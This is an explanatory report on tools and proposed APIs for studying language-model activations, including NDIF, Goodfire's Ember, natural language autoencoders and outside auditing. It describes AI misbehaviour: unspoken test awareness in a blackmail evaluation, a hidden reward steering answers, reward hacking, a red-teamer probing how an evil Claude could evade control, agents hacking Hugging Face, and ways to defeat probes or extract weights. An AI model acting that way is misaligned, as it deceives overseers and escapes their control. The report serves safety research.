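Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python library whose version 0.8.4 dates from 23 November 2026. In the code, the researcher names a layer, reads its output and can assign new values to it. The library records these instructions, and they take effect when the model runs, although the code looks as if it were running the model immediately.

Fiotto-Kaufman's team calls the record an intervention graph. Each operation is a simple step, such as selecting one token's activation or adding two vectors, and links show which steps use the results of others. Some links, called getters, carry a value from the model into the researcher's calculation. Others, called setters, replace a value in the model with a result from that calculation. The graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same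 run, since layer 5 has already finished by then.

The researcher's computer needs only a description of the model listing the names and sizes of its parts, so a laptop can prepare an experiment on a model with 405 billion parameters. NNsight can also test the experiment with placeholder data of the right dimensions, which catches many mistakes before the experiment runs on the server.

When the researcher submits the graph, NDIF passes it to the processors that hold the model. These processors run the model and carry out each step of the graph as soon as the values it needs are ready. The researcher then receives the values marked with `.save()`, and the server discards the rest.

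### Patching one prompt into another

One of the team's demonstrations uses activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another to find out what information it carries. The demonstration runs Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Unmodified, the model completes the second with "Paris".

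The experiment reads the activation for the last token of "Colosseum" after the sixth of the model's 32 layers. It then writes this vector over the activation for the last token of "Louvre" at the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model outputs "Rome", although the prompt still mentions the Louvre.

The same code can run on the researcher's own machine or, with the setting `remote=True`, on NDIF. In the remote version, almost everything happens on the server:

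| Step | Where it happens | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher writes the experiment | Researcher's computer | Nothing |
| NNsight submits it | Between the two | Two prompts and a short list of operations |
| The first six layers process both prompts | Server | Nothing |
| The Colosseum activation replaces the Louvre activation | Server | Nothing |
| The other 26 layers process the result | Server | Nothing |
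| NNsight downloads the saved values | Between the two | One token, or all the logits |

The last row depends on what the researcher saves. The copied vector has 4,096 numbers and stays on the server. But the demonstration code saves the model's whole output, which includes more than two million logits, one for each of 128,256 vocabulary tokens at every position in both prompts. With one more operation, the server could pick the most likely token and return only that.

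The result shows that by the sixth layer, a single activation holds enough information about the landmark to change the model's answer. It also shows that the model uses that information, which a successful probe would not show. One pair of landmarks is weak evidence, so a proper study would repeat the swap with many prompts, and at every layer and token position, to find out where it works.

Researchers can also replace activations with values they choose. In another demonstration on the same model, the team set three neurons to a high value while the model processed the prompt "The truth is the". This reversed the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie".

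### Sharing a model and running strangers' code

Sharing a loaded model saves time because loading usually takes longer than the experiment. On a machine with four high-end processors, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch 32 examples. Loading time is roughly proportional to model size. NDIF keeps its models loaded and adds a fairly constant communication delay, so in the team's tests it was faster than a private machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

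Everyone who uses a model on NDIF shares one copy of it. In the version the paper describes, experiments run one after another, and the team planned to combine several users' experiments into a single forward pass. A change to an activation lasts for only one run, so a researcher who disables a layer doesn't affect the next person's experiment. Users can also work with a copy of the weights. This reveals nothing new when the weights are public, but a company would have to block it before using the design for a closed model, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider technically feasible.

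Running strangers' code is a security risk. Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers, accepted any code they submitted, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model for safety. The intervention graph made separate copies unnecessary because it was a list of known operations rather than arbitrary code. It was still very flexible, since NNsight supported gradients, training loops and all 217 basic array operations in PyTorch, the software that most of these researchers already use.

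NNsight now sends experiments as source code, which still works when the researcher and the server have different versions of Python. Source code is harder to check than a list of operations, so a server that accepts it needs other ways to stop one user's program from accessing another user's data.

### The size of the data

Activations take up far more space than text. In Llama 3.1 8B, one token's activation at one layer takes about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. A researcher training a probe on 10,000 texts of 100 tokens each would have to download about 8 gigabytes to get one layer's activations for every token. That would take a little over two minutes at 60 megabytes per second, the speed in one of the NDIF team's tests.

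| What the researcher downloads | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 32 layers | 262 GB | 73 minutes |
| Activations from one layer | 8.2 GB | 2.3 minutes |
| A finished linear probe for one layer | 8 KB | Almost none |

It is therefore much better to train the probe on the server and download only the result. For the same reason, NDIF did much better than Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, in a test of activation patching. Petals runs interventions on the user's computer, so the activations have to travel there and back in the middle of a run. Without interventions, the two systems performed about equally well.

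### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small university could run the same kind of service. The pilot ran at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025, with 16 researchers from seven European countries, chosen from 29 applicants.

The server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and three models occupied all eight. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B took five, the 8-billion-parameter version took two, and GPT-2 small took one. The software couldn't place two models on the same processor, so GPT-2 small had one to itself, although its weights need only about 1% of the memory.

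Participants mostly used activation patching and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation from a middle layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Traffic grew to more than 700 requests on one day in late June, and the server handled most requests successfully.

The most serious complaints were about interruptions and activation downloads, which sometimes took as long as 30 minutes. Models split across several processors occasionally crashed. Users asked for automatic retries, compressed results, newer small models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and a way to switch models during a session. They also wanted to combine steps into one job, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. Compression and combined jobs would reduce the amount of data to download.

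The feedback was favourable but came from few people. Participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half said the service saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third said 30 to 50%, and one person reported more, which would fit a total of six respondents. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. The pilot is good evidence that a modest university can run such a service, but weaker evidence that the service let participants study models they couldn't have studied otherwise.

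The team also tried the software on AMD processors at a university supercomputer. The model code needed only small changes, but the supercomputer gave each job a fixed time limit, whereas an endpoint has to be available continuously. Ansbach planned to keep its own server open to selected users after the pilot.

### Goodfire's Ember

In December 2024, the company Goodfire launched Ember, which offered a more packaged kind of access. Goodfire described it as the "first hosted mechanistic interpretability API", although the NDIF paper had appeared five months earlier. Ember supported the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

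Ember's customers worked mainly with features instead of raw activations. Features are patterns in the activations that seem to match a recognisable idea, such as "conciseness". Goodfire found them with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could search for features by meaning, or find the ones that differed between two sets of conversations. They could strengthen or weaken a feature, or set a rule that applied only under certain conditions. In one example, the model stops writing when its pirate features exceed 0.75. Goodfire suggested a more practical rule that would detect attempts to get around the model's safety training and strengthen its refusal feature.

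Customers could also see which features were active at each token and export their values to train a classifier. Goodfire used three features to build a classifier that labeled the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

AI Engineer, which runs a conference for software developers, describes a 2025 demonstration of Ember. The presenter gave a Llama model an email address and told it to keep the address secret. The model agreed but revealed the address as soon as the presenter asked for it. With Ember, the presenter could pick a token in the answer, look at the features behind it and change the model's behaviour. This showed that a user could find and alter one failure, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will keep secrets.

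Ember took less work to use than NDIF, but it limited researchers to the features in Goodfire's dictionary. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could ask for access, and Goodfire judged each request. Removing the features was a reasonable precaution for a public product, but anyone studying dangerous behaviour would have needed them.

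The service seems to have ended. AI Engineer reports that Goodfire deprecated the demonstration interface and the API in February 2026, though Goodfire's launch post and *Quickstart* give no closing date. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire now promotes a different product, Silico, a platform where teams can request access to train and debug models.

An experiment that used Ember would be easier to rebuild elsewhere than one that used a retired OpenAI model, because the Llama weights are still public and Goodfire promised at launch to publish its autoencoders too.

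### Differences between architectures

An experiment that works on one model often needs changes before it runs on another, even on the same server. In GPT-2's code, for example, the list of layers is named `transformer.h`, while in Llama's it is `model.layers`. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library built on NNsight that uses the same names for the main parts of more than 50 models.

Wrong names at least produce an error message, but version 4.54 of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that contains the code for most of these models, introduced a more dangerous problem. Layers in Llama and Qwen had returned a tuple whose first item held the activations, and after the update they returned the activations directly. As a result, `output[0]` selected the activations for only the first prompt in a batch instead of all of them. According to Dumas, the update caused silent bugs in many interpretability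 experiments.

To catch such errors, nnterp tests each model when it loads. It checks, among other things, that the activations have the expected dimensions and that changing them affects the output. These tests caught the Transformers problem on the first day, though Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees. An older library, TransformerLens, avoids inconsistent names by rewriting the code for every architecture. That takes work for each new model and can make the results differ slightly from those of the original code.

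When Dumas's paper appeared, nnterp did not yet support remote experiments, and Dumas was exploring how to add that support. NDIF now lists nnterp among its tools.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

With suitable software, a researcher can run the same experiment on 50 open-weight models. Safety researchers also want to know whether the results hold for the strongest closed models. Outsiders can't check this directly because they would need the closed models' activations, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

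Some findings carry over to commercial models. Carlini's extraction method worked on OpenAI's models as well as on open-weight ones, so their output layers had the same basic structure. Size alone may not be a barrier either. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though it presents this as a working hypothesis. The Information describes the work as controversial in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, an article prompted by talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

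The same essay warns against generalising from one model. Early interpretability researchers studied an image model called InceptionV1 and could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Many concluded that neural networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata reports that with a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this is right, much of the field drew a general conclusion from the quirks of one design. Outsiders know little about the architectures of current closed models, so they can't rule out similar surprises.

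Training also affects prompt recovery. Nazir's team recovered fewer prompts from Llama 3 Instruct than from Llama 2 Chat, an earlier model from the same developer, and their inverter for Llama 2 transferred poorly to Mistral 7B.

Another problem is that researchers have often studied weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would score 25%. In 2024 the typical newly released open-weight model had about ten times as many parameters as the typical model under study. NDIF makes larger models available, but its Llama 3.1 models are now more than two years old. Researchers may learn little from them about behaviours that appear only in the newest systems, such as working on their own for hours.

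How much carries over also depends on what a researcher wants to reuse. A researcher can't simply apply one model's probe to another, because the activations may differ in length and the same direction can mean different things. The method for building the probe is more likely to carry over. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported a clear signal in models' activations when they reward hack, or cheat on a task to earn a high score, and Goodfire built probes that detect it. A company could follow the same steps with its own closed model, but it would have to measure the new probe's error rate separately.

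A detection method's failures on open-weight models are more likely to carry over to closed models than its successes. If a probe misses lies told by an open-weight model, that is a good reason not to trust the same method on a closed model without further testing. Even a probe that catches every lie in the open-weight model may miss some in the closed model, and only someone with access to the closed model's activations can find out.

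## Proposals for an interpretability API to closed models

A developer could let outsiders test probes on a closed model without handing over its weights by offering activations through its API. No company appears to sell this, but researchers have discussed versions of it since 2023. The first detailed proposal left activations out because they were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Those methods have since become useful enough for Anthropic to apply them to its own models before release. Activations are still sensitive, but how sensitive depends heavily on the API's design.

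### Three proposals for outside access

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access outside researchers needed. None of the 25 interpretability papers in the review relied only on an API. Fourteen used models that the researchers' own organisations had built, nine used open models, and two used a mixture.

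One proposed "research API" would let trusted users see the logits, fine-tune the model and choose how it samples. It would also keep old versions available and provide more information about how each model was trained. By design, it would not let users read or edit activations or weights.

But they also pointed out that some interpretability research doesn't require seeing activations. A researcher can train a probe on activations that stay on the server, or switch off part of a model without knowing the values it held. One of their interviewees thought outsiders could map where a model represents some kinds of information without seeing the activations. Another objected that such a service would still reveal the number and sizes of the model's components.

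Two papers from January 2026 divide outside access into levels. One, by Charnock and colleagues, describes three levels for evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities. The second level, which they call grey-box, adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, a choice of sampling methods and the outputs of safety classifiers. Their definition of grey-box access includes reading activations, but their list of what the level provides does not. Only the third level gives full access to activations, gradients and logits. An evaluator offered "grey-box access" should therefore ask what it includes.

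*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. Auditors would receive logits at the first level, use the model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) at the second, and have white-box access to every model at the third.

| | Bucknall and Trager | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
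|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Trusted researchers | Outside evaluators | Professional auditors |
| Log-probabilities or logits | In the basic research API | Log-probabilities at level 2 of 3, logits at level 3 | Logits at level 1 of 4 |
| Activations | Left out | Level 3 | Some internals at level 2, everything at level 3 |
| Feasibility when published | Plausible with existing technology | Level 2 "clearly within reach" | Level 1 achievable, level 2 by mid-2026, level 3 possibly in early 2027 |

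The proposals are not independent, since Casper and Homewood worked on both of the 2026 papers and Bucknall and Trager contributed to the second. Despite this overlap, logits are at the lowest level in one paper and the highest in the other, so even people who have worked together on the question have no settled view of how sensitive logits are.

The audit levels also differ in cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. Few academic groups could pay that much, so a research API would give access to people who could not get it through audits.

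### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable models. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what this means in practice. Appropriate access can follow best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative process. The Code does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

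Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own three levels. They conclude that best practice probably requires only black-box access, including to the model's written reasoning and to versions with fewer safeguards. They class log-probabilities as state of the art because OpenAI had previously provided them, and activations as more innovative because no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model. On this reading, a company may offer activations to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test, but has no clear duty to do so.

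Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. This interpretation also ties the standard to what companies already do, so one company giving evaluators access to activations might raise expectations for all its competitors. Expectations could fall if companies generally cut back access to log-probabilities.

### Reading activations in plain English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, provides the strongest evidence that activations can reveal something not visible in the text. It presents a tool trained to turn an activation into a short English description.

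A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = E[ ‖h − R(V(h))‖² ]

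Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's description and R is the reconstructor. Omitting important information from the description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it.

The team reports the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, that share is 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

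The formula doesn't require readable English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

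### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in normal use. If the model internally detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over. Testers usually notice this detection only when the model's output mentions it.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

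The researchers then measured how often this happened across 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each response, produced a description for each, and had another model check whether any description referred to a test. The check flagged more than 5% of the responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model had never mentioned being tested.

For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true background rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so a result just above 5% is, on its own, little evidence of a rate above background.

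Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the team checked whether the measurement changed when it should. In all six evaluations where the team steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, the measurement rose or fell accordingly. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measurement or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These checks support using NLAs to compare evaluations, but they don't show that a result of 20% means the model is aware of the test 20% of the time.

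Another experiment tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected the model's behaviour. A user asked for an odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

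That behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API, so an outsider with only that access could not have checked the result.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, so the team looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

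### The limits of the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many false details. Given a passage about Korean history, the tool might name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the passage itself, but they have no such reference for claims about what the model is computing.

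The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer something that the activation does not contain. Simple probes are less able to do this. The choice of layer also matters. In a test on a model with a deliberately hidden goal, an NLA for a layer just before the middle revealed the goal's cause, but an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

The computation required is another obstacle. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, took 16 high-end processors a day and a half, not counting the first stage. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens, and the team considers this impractical for longer conversations.

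Later work on open-weight models gives some independent support. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify facts such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read natural language autoencoder descriptions of a few activations than when it read the essay itself. So the activations contained information that the model did not use when asked directly.

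This evidence alone doesn't make a case for returning raw activations. Anthropic built its NLAs from copies of the model, which outsiders don't have, so a developer would probably have to train the tool and run it for them. The developer might not need to train a new one for every update. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained for, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried.

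### How much access a lie detector needs

Probes need far less data than a full set of activations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. They varied how many labelled conversations the detectors learned from and how much of the model the detectors had access to. They scored the detectors by AUC, where 1 is perfect.

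| What the detector sees | Labelled conversations | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

One layer near the output provided almost all the benefit. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although the detector for Mistral's model kept improving. Even for that one layer, the detectors used only the average of the activations over all the tokens in a reply, compressed to 256 numbers.

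The scores come from lies the models were instructed to tell. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which the model changes its answer because the question seems harmful, two detectors did no better than chance. More access sometimes made the results worse, and log-probabilities alone worked better than activations. A developer that offered activations would therefore help outsiders detect the kinds of lies they had already collected, but not necessarily new kinds.

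### What activations give away

Activations reveal a model's hidden dimension, which is the length of each activation vector. If the API returns activations from every layer, they also reveal the number of layers. A user who has both the final-layer activations and the logits can recover the output layer almost as easily.

The toy model from the 2024 extraction attack shows how. For its first two prompts, the last activations were (1, 1) and (2, 0), and token B's logits were 1 and 4. If u and v are B's two weights in the output layer, then

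u + v = 1 and 2u = 4

so u is 2 and v is −1, which are the true weights. The same calculation works for every other token.

For a real model, let X be a table of last activations, with one row per token position, and Z the table of logits at the same positions. With as many independent rows as hidden dimensions,

W = X⁻¹ Z

The 2024 attack recovered the output matrix W only up to an unknown linear transformation, because it used the logits Z without the activations X. Having both removes this ambiguity. If the API returns activations from before the rescaling step, the user can rescale them, and any learned multipliers in that step become part of the recovered matrix.

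A model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 would require 8,192 positions, which a few long documents could supply, so limiting the number of requests would offer little protection.

Withholding the full logits would help much more. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the output layer has about 1.05 billion weights. A list of 20 log-probabilities gives only 19 usable equations, because they all share an unknown constant. A user would need at least 55 million positions to solve for the weights, and rare tokens would rarely appear in the lists. A provider could also withhold the last activations and return only those from earlier layers.

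Access to earlier layers poses a different risk. Someone with the activations from two adjacent layers has the complete input and output of the computation between them, and could train a new layer to imitate it. This attack is inferred and has not been demonstrated on a large model. Bucknall and Trager state that comprehensive access to activations makes it possible to infer the weights approximately "without significant difficulty", but they don't demonstrate this.

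The inference is plausible because activations provide much more training data than text. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each layer has roughly 860 million parameters, and every token supplies 8,192 target values for it. A copyist would therefore need at least 105,000 tokens to have as many equations as unknown parameters in a layer. The real number would probably be much higher, because the equations are nonlinear and many tokens provide similar information. But the copyist could train all 80 layers separately and at the same time, which is impossible with text alone.

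Small errors could build up across 80 imitation layers. Someone copying the model could reduce them by training the assembled copy a little more. How well this would work on a large commercial model is unknown.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cites earlier studies that partly reconstructed a model's input from its activations. An activation endpoint for a finished product might therefore also expose a deployer's hidden prompt or the model's hidden reasoning.

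### Comparing the designs

The amount of data that leaves the server is a useful first measure of the risk. With 8,192 values of two bytes each in 80 layers, one token's activations take up

8,192 × 2 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB. A 1,000-token reply would produce 1.3 GB. A probe score is a single number, and the compressed data that Goyal and colleagues used would take up about 512 bytes for the whole reply at the same precision.

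| Design | What leaves the server | Research it allows | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.3 MB per token for all layers | Probes and open-ended searches for patterns | The output layer, and probably data for imitating other layers |
| Server-side experiments | Results, up to a set allowance | Probes, steering and patching | Whatever fits in the allowance |
| Probe scores only | One number per token or reply | Tests for known properties | Little, if the provider controls the probe |
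| Fixed features or descriptions | Feature values or text | Finding hypotheses to test | Possibly hidden prompts and reasoning |
| Added noise | The same amount of data, less accurate | Probes for strong signals | A less accurate copy |
| Query limits | Data for a limited number of tokens | Small studies | Still the output layer, if users get last activations and full logits |
| Vetted users | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Theft from, or misuse by, an approved user |
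| Secure facilities | Findings that the company approves | Potentially everything | What visitors remember |

Raw activations are the most flexible option because researchers can apply methods invented after the provider built the API. They also leak information that helps others copy the model, which makes it hard to justify offering them to the general public. A provider could reduce the leak by returning activations from only one middle layer, about 16 KB per token. Someone copying the model could still train the lower part of a new model to reproduce those activations from the same text, but without activations from adjacent layers, they would have to imitate dozens of layers at once.

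### Running experiments on the server

A closed developer could copy NDIF's approach, in which researchers send instructions to the model and receive only the results. But those results can still reveal activations. For example, a researcher can make a simple probe by subtracting the average activation of one group of texts from that of another. If each group contains only one text, the probe is just the difference between two activations.

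Checking what kind of result a user requests is therefore not enough. The provider could instead limit how much data each user downloads. An allowance of 1 MB a day would cover about 60 linear probes but less than one token's activations from all 80 layers. It would also slow the export of a copied layer, whatever program the user ran. A layer with 860 million parameters takes up about 1.7 GB at two bytes per parameter, or nearly five years' allowance. Storing the weights less precisely could cut this to a little over a year, and using several accounts could cut it further, so the provider would still have to know who its users were.

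The API would need separate limits on editing activations. If users could set the last activation to any vector and read all the logits, they could reveal a whole row of the output layer by setting one value to 1 and the rest to 0. The provider could prevent this by allowing edits only in middle layers and returning only text or a few log-probabilities.

Auditors may object that the company can watch their experiments and learn what they are testing for. Brundage and colleagues say secure test environments should prevent this. A contract that forbids the company's model developers from seeing a research API's logs would be easier to arrange, but outsiders would have to trust the company to follow it.

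### Scores, and whether users could defeat the probe

An API that returns only probe scores leaks very little if the provider chooses the probe, but much more if users can supply their own. A linear probe multiplies each value in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a probe with one weight of 1 and the rest 0 returns a single value. With one such probe for each value, a user could recover an entire 8,192-value activation in 8,192 probes. The provider could avoid this by training every probe itself and requiring a minimum number of training examples.

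Scores cover only the properties that someone thought to measure, and users must trust that they come from the right model. Goyal and colleagues tested a related kind of cheating on small classifiers, in which a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the classifier's decision could not detect this. Access to either logits or activations made detection easier, because false internal values are harder to make consistent with the input. A service that returns one score lacks this protection, although hardware that signs each response could restore some of it.

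A more serious objection is that users could learn to defeat a published probe. If a company uses a probe to block harmful conversations and also returns its score, a user could submit many versions of a harmful request and keep the ones that lower the score but still get a useful answer. This is an inference, not a reported case, but Goyal's detectors did poorly on new kinds of lies, which shows that a probe can have large blind spots for such a search to find.

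Users who can fine-tune the model might also train it to behave badly without raising the probe's score. If they can define their own training loss, they could add the score to it. With ordinary fine-tuning, they could collect harmful answers that had low scores and train the model on those.

The provider could respond by using different probes for research and for its live safeguards. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the probes may share blind spots. The provider could also refuse to return scores for fine-tuned models, and report only the average score for a group of 100 different prompts, rounded to two decimal places. Changing one prompt's score by 0.5 would move the average by 0.005, which rounding would often hide. A user could get around this by submitting 100 near-copies of one prompt, so the provider would have to check for duplicates.

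The developer could also train the model to pass a published lie detector without making it lie less. Auditors therefore need probes the developer has not seen, which is a reason to let them train their own on the server.

### Features and descriptions chosen by the provider

A fixed set of features, like the one Goodfire offered through Ember, may lack the one an investigator needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained, in an earlier study, to exploit flaws in the system grading it. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help the agent find the cause, but NLA descriptions did, even when the agent had no access to the training data.

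A hosted natural language autoencoder (NLA) could be more useful than a feature list, but researchers would have to treat each description as a lead to investigate. They could test some leads with ordinary API access, for example by making a prompt more realistic and checking whether references to testing disappeared. Researchers could instead use an Activation Oracle, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about an activation. They could then ask about exactly what interests them. But in Anthropic's tests, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, and the answers sometimes included made-up details stated with confidence.

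Descriptions could also leak more than their length suggests. They sometimes quote the input word for word, and a description of an activation from hidden reasoning might paraphrase that reasoning. Anyone with the reconstructor could turn a description back into an approximate activation, so a provider would have to keep the reconstructor private. Filtering descriptions for secrets would help, but might also remove the evidence a safety researcher was looking for.

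### Noise and query limits

Adding noise to activations makes them less useful to people trying to copy the model, but it affects honest researchers in much the same way. Recovering one token's output-layer weights and fitting a linear probe to full activations both require finding 8,192 numbers, which predict the token's logit in the first case and a label in the second. Users can reduce the effect of noise on both tasks by collecting more data.

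Moderate noise in the API's outputs could protect the model somewhat more than it harms research. A probe can work well with a roughly correct direction, but a copied layer needs accurate weights, especially if 79 other layers will add their own errors. Noise would be least suitable for studying weak signals, which may include the early signs of a dangerous behaviour.

Query limits separate the two groups poorly. At 100 tokens per reply, the 100 to 3,000 conversations in Goyal's experiments produce 10,000 to 300,000 tokens. The lower figure already exceeds what someone needs to recover the output layer from full logits and last activations, and the higher one exceeds the theoretical minimum for imitating other layers. Limits work better when the API returns less data per token.

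### Vetted users and secure facilities

Bucknall and Trager suggest giving more trusted researchers more sensitive access, but only as much as each project needs. A company could then offer scores to many people and server-side experiments to a few. Vetting can't stop an approved user's computer from being hacked, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Limits on how much data each user can retrieve would reduce the damage from a hack, but not from this transfer of knowledge.

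The company might also favour researchers who were unlikely to criticise it. Bucknall and Trager propose having a board independent of the company's own research decide who gets access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated programme. Either could make selection fairer, although someone would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent researchers from publishing the details others need to check their work.

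The most sensitive experiments could take place in secure facilities. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers, where a separate team studies confidential information without passing it to people who could exploit it. Visitors could examine all the activations on the company's premises and take away only approved findings. This arrangement suits a few expensive audits better than everyday research, and the company could suppress embarrassing results by refusing to approve them. An agreement could allow the company to withhold only security-sensitive details and let an independent reviewer settle disputes.

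Secure hardware might eventually offer similar protection remotely. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Their system keeps the evaluator's tests secret from the company and the model secret from the evaluator. As of January 2026, they had tried it only on small models not in commercial use.

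## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work on their premises instead of offering deeper access through an API. These embedded assessments let a few people see information that no API returns, such as training records, internal monitoring and a model's raw reasoning. So far, they have involved little research on activations.

### From outside testing to work on site

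OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's raw reasoning to look for deception or sandbagging. Testers signed confidentiality agreements that covered the outputs of unreleased models, and they needed OpenAI's written approval to publish.

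METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, obtained broader access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

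Wiblin, a podcaster, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as METR's collaborators. For the project, a red-teamer (someone who looks for weaknesses by acting as an attacker) worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. They imagined being an evil version of Claude and tried to work out how it could start operating outside the company's control without getting caught. The answer depends on Anthropic's monitoring as well as on Claude, so nobody could have found it through Claude's API.

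### The evidence from the July incident

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, while OpenAI was running them on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on site in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the evidence they had.

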